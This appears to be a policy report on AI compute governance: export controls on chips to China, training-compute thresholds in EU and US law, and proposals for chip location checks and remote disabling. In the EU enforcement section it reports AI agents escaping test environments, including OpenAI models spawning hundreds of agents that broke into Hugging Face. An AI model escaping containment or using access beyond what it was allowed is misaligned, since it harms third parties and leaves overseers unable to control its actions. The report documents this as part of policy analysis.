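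A match identifies the chip that created the starting numbers. A developer could create them on one chip and train on another, but it would have little reason to. Separately, three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model partly on Blackwell chips. Neither the match nor their account shows where the chips were, and the companies may have rented them abroad.

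The findings weaken one common argument against the controls. If Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 were trained on Blackwell chips, their quality doesn't show what Chinese developers can do without those chips. The findings don't affect the evidence from DeepSeek's V3, because DeepSeek had disclosed the H800s it used.

Chinese developers may still have been short of chips, despite these findings. Unemployment Labs estimated that five of the training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000, but had little confidence in the figure. Even if all of them were B300s, 12,000 chips would equal only about 30,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's comparison with a Huawei site implies that the largest American AI data centre has more than a million H100-equivalents. If the estimate is roughly right, Chinese developers trained strong models with a small number of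 very good chips, so some of their efficiency may be real.

Huawei's chips were mostly used to run these models. DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) attributes much of the demand for the chips to that model. But when DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely use them for the main stage of training large ones. One exception is Zhipu, which says it trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips.

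### The argument that the controls backfired

The best argument against the controls concerns how they may affect future Chinese chips, rather than current output. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips and software, so Huawei struggled to find demanding customers before the controls. Now Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order its chips, and Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion. Epoch AI thinks feedback from Chinese AI developers could improve the performance of Huawei's chips faster than expected from their specifications, though it thinks this process is only beginning.

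Chinese models have also kept up, trailing the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent in March 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reports. That percentage is the difference between two scores of about 1,500 on a scale based on users' votes, and it means users would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of direct comparisons.

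### The argument that the controls worked

Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei already sells every chip it can make. The Institute for Progress argues that limits on chipmaking equipment cap Chinese output, and that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever Washington did. If so, American chips would add to China's computing power without replacing Chinese ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

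Anthropic, an American AI developer that supports the controls and competes with the Chinese companies, says Chinese models are close to American ones because of the companies' talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's answers. Distillation would make a Chinese model cheap to train without making its developer any better at finding new methods.

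The supply argument is convincing for the next year or two. If Huawei can't get more HBM, a ban on Nvidia's chips can't increase the number of Ascends it makes. The argument is weaker over a decade, because guaranteed customers and higher prices give Chinese companies more reason and more money to build memory and chip factories. The controls probably reduced China's computing power in the short term and increased its investment in chipmaking. No one knows yet whether that investment will outweigh the limits on equipment.

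According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress also estimated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training compute would imply a lead of about 13 months, roughly half of which Chinese developers recover through distillation. This estimate covers the whole compute gap, whatever caused it. If lower spending alone would have left China 7.5 times behind, the controls would account for the remaining factor of 2.1. That would be about three and a half of the 13 months, assuming each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead. With a smaller gap in spending, the controls would account for more.

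### What would tell the two apart

Free sales of the H200 in China would have shown whether the ban had been sheltering Huawei from competition. A fall in Huawei's orders and prices would have meant that it had, while steady orders and prices would have meant that American chips were adding to Chinese supply. Beijing refused most of the chips, which prevented the comparison.

Huawei's output in 2027 will provide another test, because the stockpile of foreign HBM should be gone by then. If Huawei makes far fewer chips with fast memory, that would show that the controls still limit production. If Chinese memory makers replace the foreign supply much sooner than Epoch AI expects, that would strengthen the case that the controls sped up substitution, especially if they progress faster in HBM than in similar products that the United States does not restrict.

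DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027, according to Singh. If V5 comes close to the best American models and its weights show no sign of Nvidia hardware, it will be much better evidence of Chinese independence than V4 was. To test whether chip scarcity leads to more efficient models, researchers would also need to know how much compute Chinese and American developers used for equally capable models, and how much of the difference came from distillation. If scarcity is the cause, the Chinese developers with the fewest chips should have improved their efficiency the most.

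## What has been learned from laws that count training compute?

Some laws use computing power to identify risky AI models without restricting who can have chips. They set a training-compute threshold, the number of operations used in training above which a model or its developer takes on legal duties. The European Union and California have such laws in force, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the United States had a national rule until January 2025. Experience so far suggests that a threshold is a workable way to decide which companies to question but a poor guide to how capable or dangerous a model is.

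### Why lawmakers count operations

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended compute as a first filter for finding dangerous models. Testing a model's abilities would be more direct, but it requires a finished model, whereas developers know roughly how much compute a model will take before training starts because they plan such expensive runs carefully. An outsider, such as the cloud company renting out the chips, can also check the figure without seeing the model.

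A high threshold also spares smaller organisations. Heim and Koessler estimated, using optimistic prices, that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million.

Compute is only indirectly connected to danger. More compute makes a model better at predicting text, better prediction tends to bring new abilities, and a more able model can do more harm if someone misuses it. Each of these relationships is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use the threshold only to pick out models for closer inspection, and use tests of each model to decide which safeguards it needs. The EU already regulates online platforms in a similar way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

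### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate of training compute, six operations per weight for each training token, can be written as a formula:

*C = 6 × N × D*

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Two of the six operations go into predicting each token, and about four into working out how to correct the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

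*6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

That is 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10^25, but little more than a third of the American threshold of 10^26.

The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they actually reach. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which is about this size, on 16,384 H100s. Each can do about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. If they ran at 40 percent of that speed for 64 days, or 5.5 million seconds:

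*16,384 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.5 million = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP*

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compared the two methods for 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. One method could therefore put a model at 8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold, and the other at 1.1 × 10^25, above it. The study recommends reporting both figures and taking their geometric mean, which would leave this model just below the threshold. For most models the difference won't matter, because the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

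### What each law requires

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Experience by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | 10^26 operations; separate reporting of large computing clusters | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety test results | About 15 months, until January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against theft | 16 months of duties, four of them with enforcement powers |
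| California's SB 53 | 10^26, plus revenue above $500 million for most duties | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | 11 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, plus revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None until 1 January 2027 |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered planned training runs as well as those under way. It also required owners of computing clusters above a set speed to report them, even if they were not training a large model. The order ended before many models had reached its threshold of 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that only two publicly available models had passed it by April 2025, three months after the revocation. Ansari's view that the order proved compute reporting workable therefore rests on very few cases.

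According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is as capable as the most advanced models and so poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than presumed, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties for systemic-risk models end. The Commission can also impose those duties on a model below the threshold that matches the most advanced ones in capability or impact.

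A much lower figure, 10^23, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers of such models have lighter duties, including adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of their training data.

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. But most of its requirements also depend on the developer's revenue, and in October 2025 outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A state agency must review the definitions every year (National Law Review).

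New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53 but, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, lacks its whistleblower protections. Both laws put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that provide compute, which could have given the state a second source for checking a developer's figures.

### The EU's first months of enforcement

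The most useful experience has come from the EU, mostly since August 2026. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Later that month its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information.

One set of requests concerned safety and security. Another, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that recipients with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. The threshold helped officials decide whom to ask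 about what, which is close to what Heim and Koessler wanted a threshold to do.

In early November, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. In one case, two OpenAI models generated more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the developers had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

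The agents in the Hugging Face attack did their damage during a test, which shows that a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. The EU AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the attack fell into a legal grey area, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the Commission already knew that both companies were building models at the frontier.

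According to the same report, the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code had recommended 100 (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*). In November several civil society groups complained that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

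### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

The thresholds date from a time when developers did nearly all of a model's training in pre-training, one long run on a huge body of text. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only that run, since later refinement usually added about 1 percent to the compute used. This advice was soon out of date, because DeepSeek spent roughly 20 percent of the training compute for its R1 model on later stages that taught it to reason. Heim then co-wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, which recommends counting all compute that directly changes the final model's weights. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

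Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from a score. Producing the attempts can take far more compute than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A regulator who counted only the learning would miss 99.8 percent of these operations.

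The imbalance is smaller for language models, which need about two operations per parameter to generate a token and six to train on it. But if a developer generates ten answers and trains on only one, generating them still takes more than three times as much compute as the training. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to generate the answers if the answers depend on the current state of the model.

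Training compute thresholds don't count the computation a model does when it answers a question. Models such as OpenAI's o1 reason at length before answering, and they can solve harder problems when given more time. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ a great deal in what they can do for a user who is willing to pay for more reasoning time.

### Distillation and borrowed data

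A developer can also get some of the benefit of a large training run without doing it. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to train a small model on the answers of a large model that took 10^26. If regulators count only the small model's training, that model falls far below every threshold for extra duties. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would add the large model's training, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26, which is above all of them. That rule is harder to apply when the large model belongs to another company, because the small model's developer may not know how much compute the large one took.

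The EU AI Act's explanatory text counts training compute broadly, including compute used to improve a model before release through pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). Erben and colleagues would exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly because an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote the data. They acknowledge that the Act's text supports counting this compute.

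Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer combines ten models that each took 10^25 operations, the total could be 10^26 or 10^25, depending on whether regulators add up the training runs or count only the largest. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest, since combining ten models does not make the result ten times as capable. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, but say they have seen no evidence that anyone would do so on a large scale.

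### Models that others modify, and small specialised ones

Many companies adapt a model that someone else has trained. Under the European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, that is:

*3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP*

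Those changes would cost more than $8 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. Even then, the Commission asks a company to document only what it changed. The rule spares nearly everyone who adapts a model, but it assumes that changes made with little compute are minor, which isn't always true. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent of its original training compute.

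Specialised models such as AlphaFold 2 can stay below the thresholds because they need little compute. The Commission's power to designate models does little about them, because it applies only to general-purpose models, and a program that designs proteins but can't write text or make pictures would probably not qualify. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but that threshold ended when the order was revoked.

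These gaps work differently from the limits on chips. Nvidia could slow a chip's links while keeping its arithmetic speed, but a developer who simply trains a model for less time gets a worse model. Staying under a training threshold is attractive only if the developer can move the work to a stage that regulators do not count. Developers have more such stages as the use of reasoning and distillation grows, though they had strong commercial reasons to adopt both anyway.

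### Where should the threshold be?

The people who drafted the EU's safety code expected it to cover 5 to 15 companies. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed the law's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Some companies will have several of those models, so the number of companies covered will be smaller. But a threshold that covers that many models no longer singles out the most advanced, and the AI Office has few people to examine them.

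Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26. The compute used for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase would cover only about a year and a half of growth. The same forecast projected that 45 to 148 models would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues therefore also suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year or tying it to the largest known training run. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to any change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

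Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to train a model with a given ability, so a regulator worried about a particular ability should lower the compute threshold over time. A regulator who wants to see the newest abilities first should raise it. Lawmakers can't choose well until they decide which of these they want, and the EU AI Act's focus on "the most advanced" models favours raising the threshold.

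Researchers who want international limits on AI disagree even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four proposals that would ban training runs above a set size. The strictest would start at 10^24 operations and the loosest at 10^27, a thousandfold difference.

### Adding other measures

California's revenue test is the main addition lawmakers have made so far. A California State Assembly committee proposed a threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million. Revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations and still avoid most of the law's duties.

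Another candidate is the number of people who use a model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examined this measure for the Commission's research centre. It is meant to identify models whose wide use could affect society on a large scale, according to CADE Project's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The measure suits harms that grow with use, such as biased answers, better than harms that need only one user, such as building a weapon with a model's help. Nobody can count the users before release, either.

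Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, and the EU safety code's drafters asked the Commission to explore thresholds based on them. These tests work best as a second step, because someone must first decide which models to test. Some researchers would instead adjust the compute count for better algorithms, a measure called effective compute. This would track ability more closely than raw compute does, but the experiments needed to measure algorithmic progress at the frontier are extremely expensive.

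### Have the predicted harms appeared?

Sastry and colleagues warned that compute governance could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. The threshold laws pose little direct risk to users' privacy, because developers report on their own training runs and nobody inspects what customers do with the models. Stricter checking could increase this risk. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could have to identify their large customers to help find undeclared training runs, though they doubt that the EU AI Act provides the legal authority.

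The risk of leaks depends on what regulators ask for. The formula based on parameters and tokens requires details that developers guard closely, while the hardware method mostly requires the number of chips and how long they ran. Asking for both makes false reports easier to detect but means a leak could expose more. EU law requires officials to keep the information confidential. There is no good evidence yet on how well this works, because Erben and colleagues finished their study before the EU duties began, and a company might never find out that a spy had copied its figures from a regulator.

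The evidence on how these laws affect small firms is mostly forecasts. California legislators added a revenue test because they expected a burden on start-ups, which they had not measured. In the EU, developers who publish their models for free lose their exemption from some paperwork once a model poses systemic risk, and falling chip prices will bring smaller developers over the threshold. Thirty or more companies had no training data summaries, so many developers had not met even the lighter duties. The work may be too much for them, or they may not want to reveal what they trained on.

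## Can controls be built into the chips, and what has the attempt set off?

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware (the basic software that runs the hardware) that reports on or limits how or where someone uses the chip. As Ansari points out, export controls assume that officials can check who is using a chip after its sale, notice when it passes through a third country and stop a barred company from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls provide none of these abilities, which is why lawmakers and researchers want such mechanisms.

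Even the company that designed a chip may not know where it is. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any AI chips had been diverted, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On 3 December 2026 Huang told a Senate committee that someone "down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" had smuggled computers containing Nvidia chips into China, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

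Huang also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list after failing to get access to inspect some shipments. Nvidia's December 2025 review found no diversion, but it could not have ruled diversion out unless Nvidia had later gained that access.

### What a chip could report or refuse to do

The table gives the main proposals and Ansari's ratings of how ready they are.

| Mechanism | What it would do | Readiness, April 2026 |
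|---|---|---|
| Location check | Estimate a chip's distance from trusted servers by timing its replies | Near-term in software: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Usage meter | Count the operations a chip performs | Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype |
| Workload proof | Show that a training run followed a rule without revealing the model or data | Requires R&D: existing chips have some of the parts, but not for large clusters |
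| Networking limit | Slow the exchange of data with chips outside an approved group | Speculative if built into the chip |
| Remote disabling | Slow or stop a chip whose licence has expired | Requires R&D, and speculative politically |

Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record how many operations it performs. They could help a regulator if companies cooperate, but Nvidia designed them to help find faults, not to stop an owner from misreporting.

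One design for remote disabling would scatter small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops working properly when the allowance reaches zero. To refill it, the owner needs a digitally signed licence from whoever controls the scheme. A block takes up to 40,000 transistors, and an H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use very little of the chip:

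*10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent*

A milder design would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so there is a commercial precedent.

The networking proposal would limit a chip to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside its approved group, while H100s can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second. This is the most doubtful of the proposals, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication between chips, and DeepSeek has already worked around the slower links on the H800.

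Apart from location checks, most of these mechanisms are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common. If work began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then the United States may have less influence over the world's chip supply, and older chips without the controls would still be running.

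### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known place sends it a message. The chip proves its identity in its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go out and back, so for a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

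*10 ÷ 2 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres*

The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every device along the way adds delay. Extra delay can only make a chip seem farther away than it is.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China, because even the southern island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. It doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia, since a chip in Singapore or part of Indonesia could also reply in that time. Radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, so a cautious regulator might allow for a chip up to 1,500 kilometres away, which would still exclude Hainan.

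More servers narrow the area, because the chip must be inside every circle. The method is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to show that a chip was on the Vietnamese side.

A slow reply may be due to a busy network or an indirect cable route, and a missing reply could mean that the chip is broken or switched off. So the check can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't show that a chip has been smuggled. If one in a hundred properly located chips failed a check, a million exported chips would produce 10,000 false alarms, though many would come from the same data centres and could be resolved together.

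A location check also can't identify who is using a chip, so it would not detect remote access. Regular checks could have shown whether Megaspeed's chips had left Malaysia, but investigators would still have needed the customer records.

Ansari cites an estimate that the system, using several dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. It could also take far less labour than inspections, so BIS could send its few inspectors to the sites where chips had not responded as expected.

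### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and its House sponsors include the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. It is one of the three bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill, which had not passed by 4 December.

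The most detailed recent text comes from Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed adding the bill to the House defence package that June. It lets the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
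- location checks using trusted servers

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. Because audits and statements count, exporters might be able to comply without changing the chip. The text also says it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or physical changes to hardware for location checks.

That wording is weaker than a ban on kill switches. The Act would not order Commerce to require one, but another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* described an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process, which would have given buyers stronger assurance.

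If the bill became law on 31 December 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce would have to report to Congress on its choice of mechanisms by late July 2027 and propose rules by late September. The requirement would apply by the end of 2027. Commerce would also have to assess stronger mechanisms by the end of 2028 and could require them during the following two years.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the first version of the bill allowed only 180 days for the main requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest buyer could prepare for them. The objection is sound, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Commerce could fix this by writing short-notice inspections into its rules.

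Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they unduly burdened American competitiveness and uncontrolled foreign chips were available in sufficient volume. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. Few foreign chips can compete with Nvidia's today, so the waiver would matter more if Huawei began exporting on a large scale.

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects the bill to create work for ten BIS employees at an average cost of $240,000 a year each. The total of $2.4 million a year is about half of 1 percent of the administration's budget request for BIS. CBO also put the cost of the bill's private-sector mandate below $214 million a year, but that covers only companies that must supply information and do not need a licence. Federal law does not count export licence conditions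 as a mandate, so the figure leaves out much of what exporters might spend on the mechanisms themselves.

### Does the technology work?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", but said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not comment.

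Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, but other evidence also suggests that it is. Independent experts told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. Alphabet's experience is only partly relevant, because the company owns both the chips and the buildings and wants the tracking to work.

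The disagreement is therefore mostly about scale. Trade associations wanted developers to validate the technology in a worldwide deployment before the government required it. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations also opposed the deployment that would provide the test. A trial in a few countries would avoid this problem, and the June text allows for one because it lets Commerce vary its requirements by region.

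Nvidia has meanwhile begun a large trial of its own with Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country the chips are in. When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, Wccftech reported that installation was optional and that it had no kill switch. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

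On 30 November, days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require the software at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the records will support BIS audits and that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

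This makes it hard to call basic location reporting "infeasible." But 100,000 chips are less than 2 percent of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and smugglers are unlikely to be among the first to install voluntary software. Nvidia's requirement also covers its cloud customers, while Huang testified that the smuggling happened several sales further down the chain. The trial would be much more informative if Nvidia published how often its software failed to confirm the location of a chip that was in the right place.

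### The dispute over the H20

Proposals to track chips had a side effect before any government required tracking. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification for advanced chips. At the end of that month, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. The regulator asked about a possible "backdoor", a hidden way into the chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

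Nvidia denied the allegation, saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The regulator published no evidence of a hidden function in the H20, and the Chip Security Act was still a bill.

The American debate over tracking chips gave Chinese officials a plausible reason to distrust the H20. Washington had just allowed sales of the chip to resume, so its talk of tracking was working against its own export policy. The security concern may have been partly an excuse for Beijing's campaign against buying the H20, and nobody can say how many sales Nvidia lost because of that concern.

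Nvidia then had to reassure both American lawmakers, who wanted proof that it could locate its chips, and foreign customers, who wanted proof that nobody could control the chips without their consent. Optional software that customers installed themselves partly satisfied both groups. Nvidia now requires the software at some companies, which will make it harder to present as simply a service to customers.

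### Security, privacy and the power to switch chips off

Nvidia's warning about hackers applies much more to remote disabling than to location checks. For a location check, a chip can reply to a message with its identity without accepting commands from the sender. Remote disabling requires chips to accept commands, so anyone who gained control of the system could shut down computing at hospitals and banks as well as a smuggler's chips.

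Location checks reveal less than usage meters, which could show a regulator when a company was training a large model. Workload proofs are meant to reveal only that the developer followed a rule, but Ansari argues that there is always some trade-off between privacy and the strength of the check. The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. This record would give BIS the inventory its inspectors lack, but it would also be useful to foreign spies.

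The objection to remote disabling is mainly political. Ansari notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, cannot shut one down remotely. Chip buyers have a recent reason for concern because Washington has already used H20 sales as leverage. If it could also switch off installed chips, a foreign data centre's entire business could be at stake in the next trade negotiation. Some buyers might prefer a slower Chinese chip that Washington could not disable.

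Aarne and Petrie suggest ways to make such mechanisms acceptable to rival governments. Experts from several countries could review an open design or create a new one together. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different answers, so neither side would have to trust the other's component. Inspectors would also test random samples from the factory. If they examined one chip in every thousand, their chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips would be:

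*1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63 percent*

Testing one chip in 300 would raise that to about 96 percent. These arrangements would require far more cooperation than the United States and China have shown, and they are excessive for a simple location check. They make more sense for a treaty that both sides want to keep.

Tracking and remote control are hard to separate politically. Foster, one of the tracking bill's sponsors, plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, with each chip verifying its licence before it could connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foreign buyers who suspect that tracking is a first step towards remote control can cite his plan as evidence.

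Location checks could also benefit those buyers. If BIS could confirm that chips in Poland or India had stayed there, it would have less reason to bring back caps like those in the AI Diffusion Rule. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), said chip security could lead to more flexible controls and larger shipments to partners. The June 2026 text asks Commerce to include any recommendations for looser rules in its report to Congress but does not guarantee any loosening, so buyers could have to accept the checks without getting easier access to chips.

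## What do these episodes imply for the design of the next controls?

In 2024 Sastry and colleagues proposed five guardrails to stop compute governance from causing needless harm. Governments have followed some of them and ignored others, so we can now tell which ones mattered.

### The five guardrails against the record

The first guardrail was to leave small-scale computing alone. Sastry and colleagues estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022, so a rule could cover them and miss almost everybody else. BIS mostly managed this. The RTX 4090 gaming card was the main exception, and the harm was small. But the remote access rule reaches further down than it may seem to. Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s, just enough to cross the rule's limit, and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed. To reach the American training threshold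 of 10^26 operations, it would need:

*10^26 ÷ (758 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about ten and a half years*

Such a cluster still costs tens of millions of dollars, so the rule spares consumers, but it covers many companies that could never train a frontier model.

The second guardrail, protecting privacy, has barely been tested because no regulator yet inspects what people compute. Sastry and colleagues suggested limiting identity checks to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing and relying on records that providers already keep, such as chip hours. The remote access rule requires more, since a data centre operator may have to check who owns its customers and even who those customers' clients are. No leak has come to light, but existing operators have until February to comply.

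Under the third guardrail, governments would use advance controls only against harms that a later fine or lawsuit could not remedy. Chips for a rival's military fit that description, because nobody can recall them once they are installed. The caps on Poland and Portugal fit it badly. Relaxing a control in return for 25 percent of the proceeds also conflicts with the guardrail, because a payment doesn't reduce a harm that money can't repair. It also gave Beijing reason to think that Washington would trade away its security rules.

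The fourth guardrail was a review at least once a year, covering both the numbers in a rule and whether the rule was achieving its goals. BIS changed its rules about that often, but elections and trade talks prompted many of the changes. The TPP limit of 4,800 has stood since October 2022, and BIS took three years to act on its own concern about rented chips. Regular reviews would probably have caught both problems sooner. Sastry and colleagues cite the American controls on dangerous pathogens as a working model, because the law requires officials to review the list at least every two years.

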